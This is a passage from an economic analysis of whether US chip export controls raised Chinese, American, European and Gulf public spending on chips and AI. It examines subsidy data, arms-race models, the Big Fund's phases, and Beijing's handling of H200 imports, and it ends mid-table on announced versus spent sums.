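*Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) extended the comparison to 2009–2024. From 2009 to 2016, between a third and two thirds of subsidies came within a year of a foreign subsidy for the same product. After 2020, the share was often 60 to 80 per cent. But over the same years, the number of measures in the data rose from about 1,100 a year to about 1,900, which would raise the share even if governments ignored each other. Subsidies kept growing in all three economies despite rising public debt.

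The same paper finds that export restrictions now last longer. About half of those introduced before 2020 were still in force a year later, compared with more than 80 or 90 per cent of more recent ones in China and the United States. Longer-lasting restrictions strengthen the incentive to invest in substitutes, although a chip programme takes much longer than the one year measured here.

### Subsidies for strategic industries

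China, the European Union and the United States now subsidise many of the same industries. In *Subsidising the Chokepoint*, Martín Espejo (2026) calculated the share of subsidy measures that cover at least one advanced technology or dual-use product (one with both civilian and military uses). Between 2009–16 and 2025–26, the share rose from 85 to 98 per cent in China, from 50 to 70 per cent in the European Union and from 33 to 76 per cent in the United States.

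China's share was so high at the start that it could hardly have risen much in response to the controls. The share changed most in the United States, which imposed them. It reached 57 per cent there in 2017–19, when Washington put tariffs on Chinese goods and added Huawei to the Entity List, and 76 per cent in 2020–22. In the contest model, a control can raise the restricting country's own spending by strengthening its rival's motive. But American officials who worried about Chinese technology had reason to favour both subsidies and restrictions, so one need not have caused the other.

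The share of measures that count as strategic is also a poor guide to a government's effort. It rises if the government drops its other subsidies, and a subsidy for many products counts as strategic even if only one of them is on the list.

*Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, an IMF paper from July by Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), estimates the value of each sector's subsidies from 2015 to 2023 based on their number, using the relationship between the two in data for 2023 and 2024. By these estimates, subsidies worldwide were about 0.5 per cent of value added in both strategic and other sectors in 2015, and rose to 1.8 per cent in strategic sectors and 0.9 per cent elsewhere by 2023.

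China accounts for most of this difference. Its subsidy rate rose more than three times as much in strategic sectors as in other industries, while the United States and the European Union directed more of their support to sectors such as agriculture and minerals. This seems to conflict with the finding that about three quarters of American subsidy measures are strategic. Part of the reason is that Rotunno and colleagues use a different list of products and estimate the value of subsidies. They also leave out tax reductions, which are an important part of American policy under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Because they infer values from counts, their method would miss an increase in spending if a government made each subsidy larger but kept the same number.

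Rotunno and colleagues' trade model suggests why a government might want to match a rival's subsidies. China's subsidy increases alone raise its exports from strategic sectors by about 12 per cent. When the model includes every country's increases, American and European electronics exports fall by up to 7 per cent. The shrinking industries also lose economies of scale, so their costs rise. A government that wants to keep an electronics industry therefore has a reason to subsidise it, even though the subsidies together lower global welfare. However, they take the subsidies as given and do not estimate how governments respond to each other.

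### American subsidies and Chinese plans

Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy*, examined more directly whether rivalry with China affects who receives US federal subsidies. They matched subsidy records with data on large US companies from 2010 to 2021, producing about 2.5 million observations, each covering one company in one year. Only 0.35 per cent of these involved a subsidy.

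A company's chance of a subsidy rose by 0.17 percentage points if China had prioritised its industry in Made in China 2025, a large increase relative to the average chance of 0.35 per cent. Greater local exposure to Chinese imports also raised the chance, but by much less. Companies in defence industries had no significant advantage, perhaps because the government supports them through military contracts instead.

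Domestic politics mattered at least as much as rivalry. Companies were 0.21 percentage points more likely to receive a subsidy if they had lobbied on bills sponsored by Democrats, and 0.28 percentage points more likely if they had lobbied on bills sponsored by Republicans. Even when a foreign programme gives a government a reason to spend, well-connected companies may influence where the money goes.

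The result for Made in China 2025 is weak evidence of matching. Lin and Zhu compare different industries, not the same industries before and after China announced the plan in 2015. Both governments may independently favour aerospace and advanced electronics for similar reasons. The researchers control for whether the United States has a comparative advantage in an industry, which helps but doesn't rule this out. Their data also show only whether a company received a subsidy, not how much, and end before the CHIPS Act.

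### How well Richardson's equations fit military budgets

Governments have sometimes followed an explicit reaction function. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Usually, though, researchers have to infer the rule from spending. With yearly data, Richardson's equation for the rival becomes

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = *lx*(*t* − 1) − *by*(*t* − 1) + *h* + error,

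and the question is whether *l*, the reaction to the other country's budget, is reliably positive.

India and Pakistan are one of the better cases for the model. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fits a fairly stable reaction of this kind, according to Smith, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. If a new technology can end a 35-year pattern, estimates based on conventional military spending may be of little use for predicting spending on AI.

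Richardson's model fits Greece and Turkey poorly, even though they have been hostile neighbours for generations. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' military budgets are linked over the long run, but not in the way the model predicts. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, treat the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses high or low military spending as a share of its economy. A government that behaves like this might respond to a threat with one large programme and then hold its budget steady. An equation that assumes a gradual response to each increase would fit such behaviour badly.

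Governments may match each other's spending even when tests find no sign of it. Budgets change slowly, so last year's budget predicts most of this year's and leaves little for the rival's spending to explain. The results also depend on which exchange rate, time lag and other influences researchers choose. Smith notes that researchers can therefore try different versions until one confirms what they already believed. Two budgets can rise together because both governments fear a third country.

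Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, reviewed this research and concluded that rivals' reactions to each other are unlikely to stay constant. Studies of many countries can still estimate an average reaction, but a particular pair may be far from the average. They also warned against studying two countries in isolation. Chinese military planners, for example, have to think about Japan, India and Taiwan as well as the United States.

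### How much governments spend in response to threats

The evidence is stronger when researchers measure the threat of conflict instead of a rival's budget. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's probability of entering a fatal military dispute, then tested whether it explained military spending alongside arms races, actual conflicts, allies' budgets, democracy and the size of the economy. A rise of one percentage point in that probability led to a 3 per cent increase in military spending.

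This is closer to Richardson's grievance term, *h*, than to his reaction term, *l*. If an export control raised the probability of a fatal clash from 5 to 10 per cent, the estimate would imply about 15 per cent more military spending, but nobody has shown that chip controls have such an effect. The probabilities also come from a statistical model of past disputes, whereas officials in Beijing act on their own view of American intentions, so a control might alarm them a great deal without making a clash more likely.

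How strongly a government responds to a rival may depend on its political system. Von Hagen Jamar (2017) found that in the long nineteenth century, democracies invested in their militaries in proportion to foreign threats, while autocracies responded less. If that pattern held today, China's government would react less strongly than an elected government facing the same threat. But nineteenth-century monarchies are a doubtful guide to a party-state with a large industrial policy, and the finding concerns armies and navies rather than chip factories.

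### Third countries that depend on American technology

American export controls can also affect spending in countries that the United States does not regard as rivals. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have regulated exports of advanced chips worldwide. The rule placed few limits on eighteen close partners, including Germany, France and Japan, but capped how much computing power most other countries could import, including the Gulf states and some members of the European Union. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

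The diffusion rule lasted only four months, so it is unlikely to have had a clear effect on yearly budgets, but governments may still have learned from it that Washington could ration their chips. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the rule, but the plan also came only weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and American companies announced a huge data-centre programme. The European Union had also begun to fund shared AI computing centres in 2024, before the rule existed.

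The Gulf states responded differently. The United Arab Emirates had set up an AI investment company, MGX, in 2024. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in the same week that Washington dropped the rule, and Humain quickly announced plans to buy Nvidia chips. For countries without a chip industry, national AI programmes and American chips are complements, because a new data centre is of little use without accelerators. Tighter limits could therefore reduce these countries' AI spending, at least until another supplier can replace Nvidia.

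Governments fear dependence on foreign AI for reasons besides export controls. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the...*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that geopolitical tension is leading more governments to pursue "sovereign AI", meaning AI capabilities they control themselves. Some are willing to pay more or accept less mature technology to get it. Bego also points to close ties between American AI companies and the US military as a source of distrust. A country could therefore increase its AI budget even if it had unlimited access to American chips.

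Private investors are also funding this expansion. Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. She considers Russia's invasion of Ukraine a major cause of the renewed interest in military technology. Investors may be responding to expected government contracts, but their investment isn't public spending on AI.

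Public AI spending outside the United States started from a low base. From 2013 to 2023, the US government awarded AI-related contracts worth more than $5.2 billion, according to figures that Lin and Zhu reproduce. The totals for Britain, Germany, France and other wealthy democracies ranged from about $30 million to just over $550 million. A European government could multiply its total several times and still spend much less than one large American cloud company. The figures cover only contracts, so they omit research grants and most public computing centres.

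Among American policies, Europe reacted most clearly to a subsidy. Martín Espejo considers the Inflation Reduction Act the strongest trigger for the rise in the European Union's strategic subsidies after 2022, because European officials feared that it would draw clean-technology investment to the United States. The Union's responses included a law to promote clean-technology manufacturing. After the pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage, it also adopted its own Chips Act, which aimed to mobilise €43 billion. Europe had not lost access to American technology in any of these cases.

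The IMF regression partly tests whether dependence leads to more industrial policy. Evenett and colleagues measured how much of each product a country imports from countries that vote differently from it at the United Nations. Countries introduced fewer industrial policy measures for products they bought from these countries in 2009–2015, and more in 2017–2023. For advanced economies, the relationship was already positive before 2020. For emerging and developing economies, it was negative before 2020 and not significant afterwards. The test would largely miss European worries about American chips, because European governments and the United States count as fairly close.

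The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence than the diffusion rule did, because it singles out Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries but not most of their neighbours. If it lasts, researchers can compare public AI spending in these five countries with spending in similar countries that it leaves out. They would have to account for Washington having chosen places where data centres were already serving Chinese customers and where AI investment was probably growing faster than elsewhere.

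## China's public funding before and after the controls

There is no similar country without controls to compare with China, so the next best evidence of how its government responded is the dates of Beijing's decisions. A programme that officials planned before a control can't be a response to it, although the control may have made the programme larger.

| Date | Chinese decision | Size | Latest US action at the time |
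|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Big Fund, phase one | 138.7 billion yuan | 2007 rule on goods with military uses |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025 | No single budget | The same |
| October 2019 | Big Fund, phase two | 204.1 billion yuan | Huawei listing, May 2019 |
| May 2024 | Big Fund, phase three | 344 billion yuan | Chip and machine rules of October 2022 and 2023 |
| Early 2025 | AI fund and venture capital guidance fund | About 60 billion yuan, and a hoped-for 1 trillion over 20 years | Rules of December 2024 and January 2025 |
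| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | No single budget | Permission for H200 sales |

### Three phases of the Big Fund

In 2014, before the United States introduced its later chip controls, China's industry ministry said the Big Fund would invest in chip design and manufacturing and promote mergers, according to the technology news site TechNode (2019). China had an economic reason for the fund because it buys most of its chips abroad. South China Morning Post's *China completes second round of US$29 billion Big Fund* reports that the country's chip imports reached $312 billion in 2018 and had overtaken its oil imports.

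Preparations for phase two also began before the Huawei listing. I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China*, with figures up to September 2017, describes a second phase that would put a larger share into chip design. In April 2018 the new fund was close to raising 120 billion yuan, according to a story that ChinaFile and Firstpost (2018) carried. The story's unnamed sources dismissed estimates of 150 to 200 billion yuan and said that people often exaggerated the fund's size to "make it sound scary".

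Eighteen months later, phase two raised 204.1 billion yuan, 70 per cent more than those sources had expected. By then, the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, cut the telecommunications company ZTE off from American parts for about three months and put Huawei on the Entity List. TechNode linked the new fund to Beijing's urgent calls for more technological self-reliance. If the plan was for 120 billion yuan, the increase is the clearest sign in the Big Fund's history that American pressure raised public funding.

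But the sources had a reason to give a low figure, because the US Trade Representative had just cited China's chip programme, including its state funding, in a report that Washington used to justify tariffs. Even if the fund grew by 70 per cent, the tariffs and export controls came so close together that nobody can tell how much each contributed to the growth.

Phase three of the Big Fund followed on 24 May 2024, and journalists connected it with the US controls. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) described it as part of an escalating technology race. Fortune (2024) suggested that American restrictions might have encouraged Beijing to invest more, as might the recent successes of Chinese chipmakers. These explanations come from reporters, not the finance ministry, which is the fund's largest shareholder.

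The phases began in 2014, 2019 and 2024, so a government that renewed its fund every five years would have launched phase three in 2024 even without controls. The fund's size is more informative than its timing. Phase two was 47 per cent larger than phase one, and phase three was 69 per cent larger than phase two. If phase three had grown by only 47 per cent, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, which is 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) less than its actual size.

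That trend may already include a response to American pressure. If phase two would have raised only 120 billion yuan without the trade war and the Huawei listing, the fund was on course to shrink. Phase three would then exceed the original plan for phase two by 224 billion yuan, five times the other estimate. The increase looks smaller relative to the economy, since the three phases were roughly 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25 per cent of China's GDP in the years they launched.

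Six large state-owned banks pledged 114 billion yuan to phase three, a third of the total, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). That equals about 80 per cent of the increase over phase two. The finance ministry contributed 60 billion yuan, Daily Sabah reports. Beijing controls the banks, so their investment still reflects a government decision, but it doesn't appear in the budget and the banks may hope to earn a return on it.

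Phase three may also have been a response to the CHIPS Act of 2022. Its $47.5 billion is close to the $52.7 billion that Congress authorised for chips in that law. Officials who wanted to match the American subsidy would have had a reason to enlarge the fund even without export controls.

### The plans and the newer funds

FDD cites passages from three Chinese plans to support its claim that the programme predates the controls. In Made in China 2025, published in 2015, officials called for better chip design, advanced packaging and breakthroughs in general-purpose chips that matter for national security. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 included integrated circuits among the industries to develop. In the plan for 2021 to 2025, officials promised research on chip design software, key equipment and high-purity materials.

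The last of these is weaker evidence than the other two. It came before the October 2022 rules but after the Huawei listing, and it covers software and equipment that Huawei and its suppliers had learned they could lose access to. Officials may have added them for that reason.

Still, Chinese planners were already looking for weak points in their supply chains. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, traces this work to a 2014 policy on basic components, materials, processes and technology platforms. An official catalogue of gaps grew from 682 items in 11 sectors in 2016 to 1,047 items in 21 sectors in 2021. US export controls can explain little about some of the additions, which concerned steel, textiles and home appliances.

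China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is its first since the chip controls of 2022 to 2025. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society calls it sharper and more security-driven than the previous plan. The new plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and five other fields. Another contributor, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that it has many aspirations but few specifics, so the stronger wording doesn't show that funding will increase.

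Part of the plan might reduce spending. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China believes the controls are pushing Beijing to use its existing computing power better. The plan continues a national network that sends work to underused data centres, and gives central planners more control over where local governments build new ones. It also encourages organisations to move to large public cloud services, which use scarce chips more efficiently than many small data centres do. Schaefer puts the rate of cloud use at about 28 per cent in China and roughly 60 per cent in the United States. She attributes the gap to Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies, which have usually kept their computing on their own premises. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research, which is now an engineering problem, but can reduce wasted computing power. If she is right,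 a chip shortage caused by export controls can lead officials to stop local governments from building unnecessary data centres.

Beijing created more funds between the two plans. A national AI fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Some of that money came from phase three of the Big Fund, so adding the two totals would count it twice. The AI fund started about six weeks after the December 2024 controls, which is very little time to plan a fund of that size, but it could have been a response to earlier controls.

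In March 2025 officials announced a venture capital guidance fund, which they hoped would draw nearly 1 trillion yuan into AI, quantum technology and other new fields over 20 years. The fund continued an existing reform. Boullenois and colleagues note that the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued measures in June 2024 to encourage investment in young technology companies. Government guidance funds had tended to avoid these companies because fund managers faced strict audits and had little freedom to make losses. A venture fund addresses that problem with or without export controls on chips.

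### How far an old policy can explain the money

Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and they have supported the industry through successes, failures and corruption scandals. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania) that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing already expects that Washington could cut off its chip supply at any time. A temporary relaxation doesn't change that expectation, so the subsidies continue.

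FDD treats self-reliance as party doctrine that American policy did not create, whereas Bresnick argues that Chinese officials spend partly because they expect to lose access. The controls since 2019 must have strengthened that expectation. Bresnick could therefore be right that another control would change little, even if China responded strongly to the earlier ones.

The old policy explains why China has a Big Fund and why its phases began when they did, but it explains the fund's growth less well. A programme's age is no guide to whether its budget would have been 300 or 344 billion yuan.

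### Chinese customers for Chinese chips

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls solved Beijing's problem of getting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and machines, because the companies now had their own reason to do so, the fear of losing foreign supply. Beijing had long been able to pay for factories, but companies resisted decades of official pressure to buy Chinese products because foreign ones were better. Made in China 2025 came with a target of 70 per cent domestic supply by the end of 2025, but after an estimated $150 billion of public funding, the share was about 30 per cent.

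For example, suppose a foreign machine earns a chip factory 100 over its life and a Chinese machine at the same price earns 85. If Washington cuts off parts and maintenance, the foreign machine earns only 40. If the probability of a cut-off is *q*, the factory expects to earn 100 − 60*q* from the foreign machine, so it prefers the Chinese one when *q* is above 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, the foreign machine is worth 94, and the government would have to pay the factory 9 to choose the Chinese one. At 40 per cent, the foreign machine is worth 76, and the factory chooses the Chinese one without a subsidy.

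A chip factory that buys Chinese machines instead of foreign ones spends the same amount. If Chinese chip factories together spend 100 on machines, a rise in the domestic share from 15 to 35 per cent gives Chinese toolmakers 20 more in sales without raising total spending. Public spending may even fall, because the government no longer needs to pay reluctant customers to buy domestic machines. The toolmakers can also use the orders to find faults and improve their products, which a subsidy for an idle factory would not achieve.

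Chinese makers of chipmaking tools had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, according to CSIS. They now supply 40 per cent of the home market for etching and thin-film deposition tools. CSIS thinks most of these gains are probably in equipment for older types of chip. It also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have half of the home market for AI chips in 2026.

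These shares could also rise if Chinese chipmakers bought fewer foreign machines. The trade data of Bonnet and colleagues suggest that they bought unusually many in 2023 and 2024. For example, if Chinese toolmakers' sales had stayed at 25 while purchases of foreign machines fell from 75 to 46, the domestic share would have risen from 25 to 35 per cent. CSIS's earlier interviews make this explanation less likely for American suppliers. Many of them reported that their sales to China were still growing, though much more slowly than they would have if Chinese factories had not been replacing American equipment.

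It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies buy domestic chips and tools because of government orders or because they fear losing foreign supplies. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. According to Bresnick, officials have since told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to get half of their machines from Chinese toolmakers. Companies that follow such orders may not be worried about supply. But Beijing had issued similar instructions before, with disappointing results, which supports CSIS's view that the controls made a difference. Better Chinese products may also have made the newer orders easier to follow.

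The evidence for redirected demand is stronger than the evidence for extra public funding. Market shares changed quickly after years of slow progress, and the controls directly affected AI chips by removing the main competitor. But the size of the effect remains uncertain. Chinese chips in total still meet only about 30 per cent of Chinese demand, so most customers have not switched or cannot.

### What Beijing did when sales were allowed

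If the controls caused the spending, relaxing them should eventually reduce it. Researchers can look for this effect because the United States licensed sales of the H20 in August 2025 and allowed sales of the stronger H200 that December.

Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying either the H20 or the H200. After Washington authorised H20 sales, the Chinese government and state media warned against relying on American chips, FDD reports. When Washington later authorised H200 sales, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips, according to CSIS. By June 2026 Beijing had still not approved any H200 imports. Bresnick reports that officials had told AI developers to run their finished models on Chinese chips, and were considering H200s for advanced research.

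In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing granted import licences case by case, and small shipments reached the mainland that summer (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators allowed them to send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

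This arrangement fits Bresnick's view that Beijing wants Chinese companies to use the best American chips while it builds up a domestic industry. Chips in Hong Kong or further abroad can give the companies computing power without taking the mainland market away from Huawei and its competitors. As of November, however, Beijing was still holding up large-scale imports from Hong Kong, and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed sales of these chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

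Public funding for technology also kept growing. Central and local spending on science and technology grew by around 5 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while total government spending grew by about 1 per cent a year, according to Boullenois and colleagues. The 2026 budget, which came three months after Trump allowed H200 sales, planned a rise of 7.1 per cent, to nearly 1.3 trillion yuan. Growth of 7.1 rather than 5 per cent adds about 25 billion yuan, but the total covers all fields of science, so chips may have received little of the increase. New rules favouring domestic products in public procurement, including software and digital infrastructure, also took effect in January 2026.

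Provincial governments and companies also continued their efforts. CSIS reports that in January 2026 Zhejiang province set a five-year target for designing and making chips at 7 to 3 nanometres. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reports that in June a group of companies and state-backed investors started a fund of 3.91 billion yuan for long-term technology research. An investment vehicle with money from the Shanghai government holds 20 per cent of the fund. Alibaba, which Washington had approved as an H200 customer, is also an investor. The fund is only about 1 per cent as large as phase three of the Big Fund, so it is better evidence of where investment is going than of how much is being invested.

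These events are evidence that Beijing does not adjust its funding to match the chips Washington currently allows, but they are much weaker evidence that the controls never raised that funding. Phase three already had its capital in 2024, and a year of licensed sales gave officials little reason to abandon a fund designed to last for many years. Washington also kept its restrictions on chipmaking machines, so Chinese factories still needed domestic ones. In the invented example, a licence changes the factory's choice only if it lowers the perceived risk of a cut-off below 25 per cent, and a licence that the next administration can withdraw may not lower it that far.

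Boullenois and colleagues conclude that Chinese companies rarely stop receiving industrial support once they start. The train manufacturer CRRC, for example, is still the seventh-largest recipient of direct subsidies among listed companies, although high-speed rail is no longer central to Chinese industrial policy because it is already competitive worldwide. Chip funding could therefore have risen because of the controls and then stayed high after the reason for the increase had gone.

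Beijing's import limits kept out most H200 chips. A government that mainly wanted computing power would have let them in, but officials accepted less of it on the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could keep their customers. The limits support those chipmakers without direct government spending, because it is AI developers who have to work with weaker chips. Figures on subsidies and state funds leave out this support.

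### The first reactions to the November 2026 rule

The United States tightened its controls again on 16 November 2026 with the rule on rented computing power and chip shipments to five third countries. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary steps to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks. Neither statement mentioned new money for chips or AI.

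The most likely retaliation was a trade restriction. China had suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November. Stan (2026) points out in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* that China could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse. Stan also describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. A government with this kind of leverage can try to get a control removed instead of paying to replace what the control blocks.

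Xi Jinping greeted Trump warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for both sides to manage disagreements they could not resolve at once. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". She said officials in Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

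State media was more defiant. *How the US uses chip curbs* (Hu and Liu, 2026), published by the Global Times a week after the summit, quoted experts who considered American efforts to hold back Chinese technology "doomed to fail". It also repeated a foreign ministry statement that China's progress relies on independent innovation and open cooperation. The ministry made that statement on 12 November, four days before the new rule, so it wasn't reacting to the rule.

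A few weeks is too little time to judge the rule's effect on funding. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, takes up the budget each March, so the 2027 budget is the first national one that could reflect the rule. Growth in science spending well above the 7.1 per cent planned for 2026 would be consistent with a response, particularly if most of the extra money went to chips or domestic computing power, though other changes could also explain it.

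### Other reasons for the spending

Apart from the controls, the most obvious reason for China's growing support for AI is the worldwide AI boom. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 mentioned AI six times, and its successor mentions it 52 times. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says AI has gone from a sideshow to a key part of the government's ambitions. The chip controls, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all arrived between the two plans. Local governments issued 235 policies with AI in the title in 2024 and 584 in 2025, according to Boullenois and colleagues. That was the largest yearly jump, and it coincided with DeepSeek's success, more than two years after the October 2022 rules.

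The AI boom explains some kinds of spending better than others. In the first half of 2024, government bodies and state-owned companies sought bids for large-model projects worth more than 1.3 billion yuan in total, over twice the figure for all of 2023. The boom could account for these projects, since they could have used any chips and public buyers in other countries were also starting to use large AI models. But it doesn't by itself explain why Beijing would turn away H200 chips when Chinese developers were short of computing power. That decision makes sense only if officials also wanted to protect the domestic chip industry or feared that chip supplies would be cut off again.

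China's weak property market could have pushed technology funding up or down. With less construction, Beijing needs another source of growth and banks need other borrowers. Some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent in 2026, according to Triolo. A shortage of good property loans would have encouraged this even without export controls. But a weak economy leaves the government with less to spend. Tax and other general revenue fell to 15.4 per cent of GDP in 2025, and average direct grants to listed companies fell in 2024 for the first time since at least 2016.

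Tight budgets affect the estimate of what China would have spent without the controls. If they would have forced cuts to chip funding, even constant funding would be a positive response. If science spending would have grown by 1 per cent a year, like the rest of the budget, instead of 5 per cent, the difference is about 45 billion yuan a year. It would be wrong to attribute all of that to the controls, since Beijing had been giving priority to science since long before them, but science spending might not have kept growing at its usual rate without them.

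Chinese industrial policy has also expanded well beyond the technologies that Washington restricts, into what Boullenois and colleagues call an "industrial policy of everything". The new five-year plan adds drones and other low-altitude aviation, nuclear fusion and brain–computer interfaces, and the industry ministry's policies on several such fields have multiplied since 2020. If support rises in nearly every advanced industry, export controls on chips can't be the main reason for the general increase. They could still explain why chips receive more than other industries, but testing this would require comparable spending figures for each field.

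The plan promises "extraordinary measures" for six fields: integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China still trails foreign competitors in all six, but the chip controls target only some of them. This is some evidence that Beijing chooses its priorities by how much China depends on foreign technology. Export controls make that dependence more dangerous, which gives officials a reason to spend more on chips, but they are also trying to end dependence in industries where foreign suppliers are still willing to sell.

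## From announced sums to money spent

Shareholders in phase three of the Big Fund promised 344 billion yuan in May 2024. In August 2026, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* called the fund "recently activated", so a large part of the money had probably not reached chip companies by then. To measure the spending response, a researcher has to trace announced sums to payments for machines or buildings.

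### From a target to a data centre

Officials often begin with a target, the amount they hope all investors together will spend. Specific investors then commit money, which they pay into a fund or company, usually in instalments. The fund or company buys shares or equipment, and the spending may eventually produce an asset, such as a working data centre. The sum usually shrinks along the way, but press reports tend to quote the initial figure.

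A target often includes money that the government doesn't have. For example, officials hope to raise 1 trillion yuan through China's venture capital guidance fund. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, by the Carnegie Endowment's Leia Wang, gives the fund's own capital as only 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) described it to a committee of the US Congress as a $138 billion fund, which is about ten times its own capital.

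Adding up commitments can count the same money several times, because the guidance fund works through three tiers. Suppose the national fund has 100 and puts all of it into a regional fund, which raises another 50 from a city government. The regional fund puts its 150 into a privately managed fund, which raises another 150 from private investors. The three funds have registered capital of 100, 150 and 300, which adds up to 550, but together they have raised only 300, of which 150 is public money.

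Reports also overstate subsidies when they add the full amount of loans and share purchases to grants. If a state bank lends a company 100 for ten years at 2 per cent interest and the market rate is 4 per cent, the company saves 2 a year. Discounted at the market rate, those savings are worth about 16 today, which is the size of the subsidy.

Converting Chinese spending to dollars at market exchange rates can understate what it buys. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the cost of a 400-megawatt data centre in the two countries and finds that China has an advantage in construction because labour is cheaper and building is faster. If construction makes up 30 per cent of the Chinese cost and would be twice as expensive in the United States, $100 spent in China buys what would cost $130 in the United States. Converting the whole sum at a purchasing-power rate for the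 general economy would overcorrect, since chips and memory trade at world prices or, under export controls, above them.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and at least 80 per cent of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Discussions were still at an early stage.

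Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) replied the next day that officials had given the same figure 18 months earlier. In January 2025, three government bodies issued guidelines on national data infrastructure. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) quoted officials' projection at the time of about 400 billion yuan (about $60 billion) of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion yuan over five years. Trivium compared this annual figure with the $760 billion it expected the largest US cloud companies to spend in 2026.

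The annual figure predates the October 2022 chip controls. In May 2022, Huanqiu's *数字基建 稳增长利器*, an article on digital infrastructure in China, forecast that a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which moves data centres to inland provinces with cheap power, would attract more than 400 billion yuan a year. The programmes differ in scope, so the comparison doesn't prove that spending plans stayed flat, but the size of the 2026 plan is no evidence that the controls raised them.

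Trivium is right about the sum, but the two projections may differ in what they cover and who pays. Fan's article covers networks and data security as well as computing, and the officials spoke of stimulating "social investment", a Chinese term for money from outside the government. Bloomberg's sources said that the 2026 plan would rely mainly on sovereign debt and state funds. If so, Beijing would be funding part of what it had earlier expected others to fund, and public spending could rise a lot even if the total stayed the same. The 80 per cent rule would also send more of the money to Chinese chipmakers.

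Officials published several more totals that summer, with different scopes.

| Date | Sum in yuan | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Over 3 trillion | Big data centres and related fields | 2021–2025 |
| January 2025 | 2 trillion | Data infrastructure | Five years |
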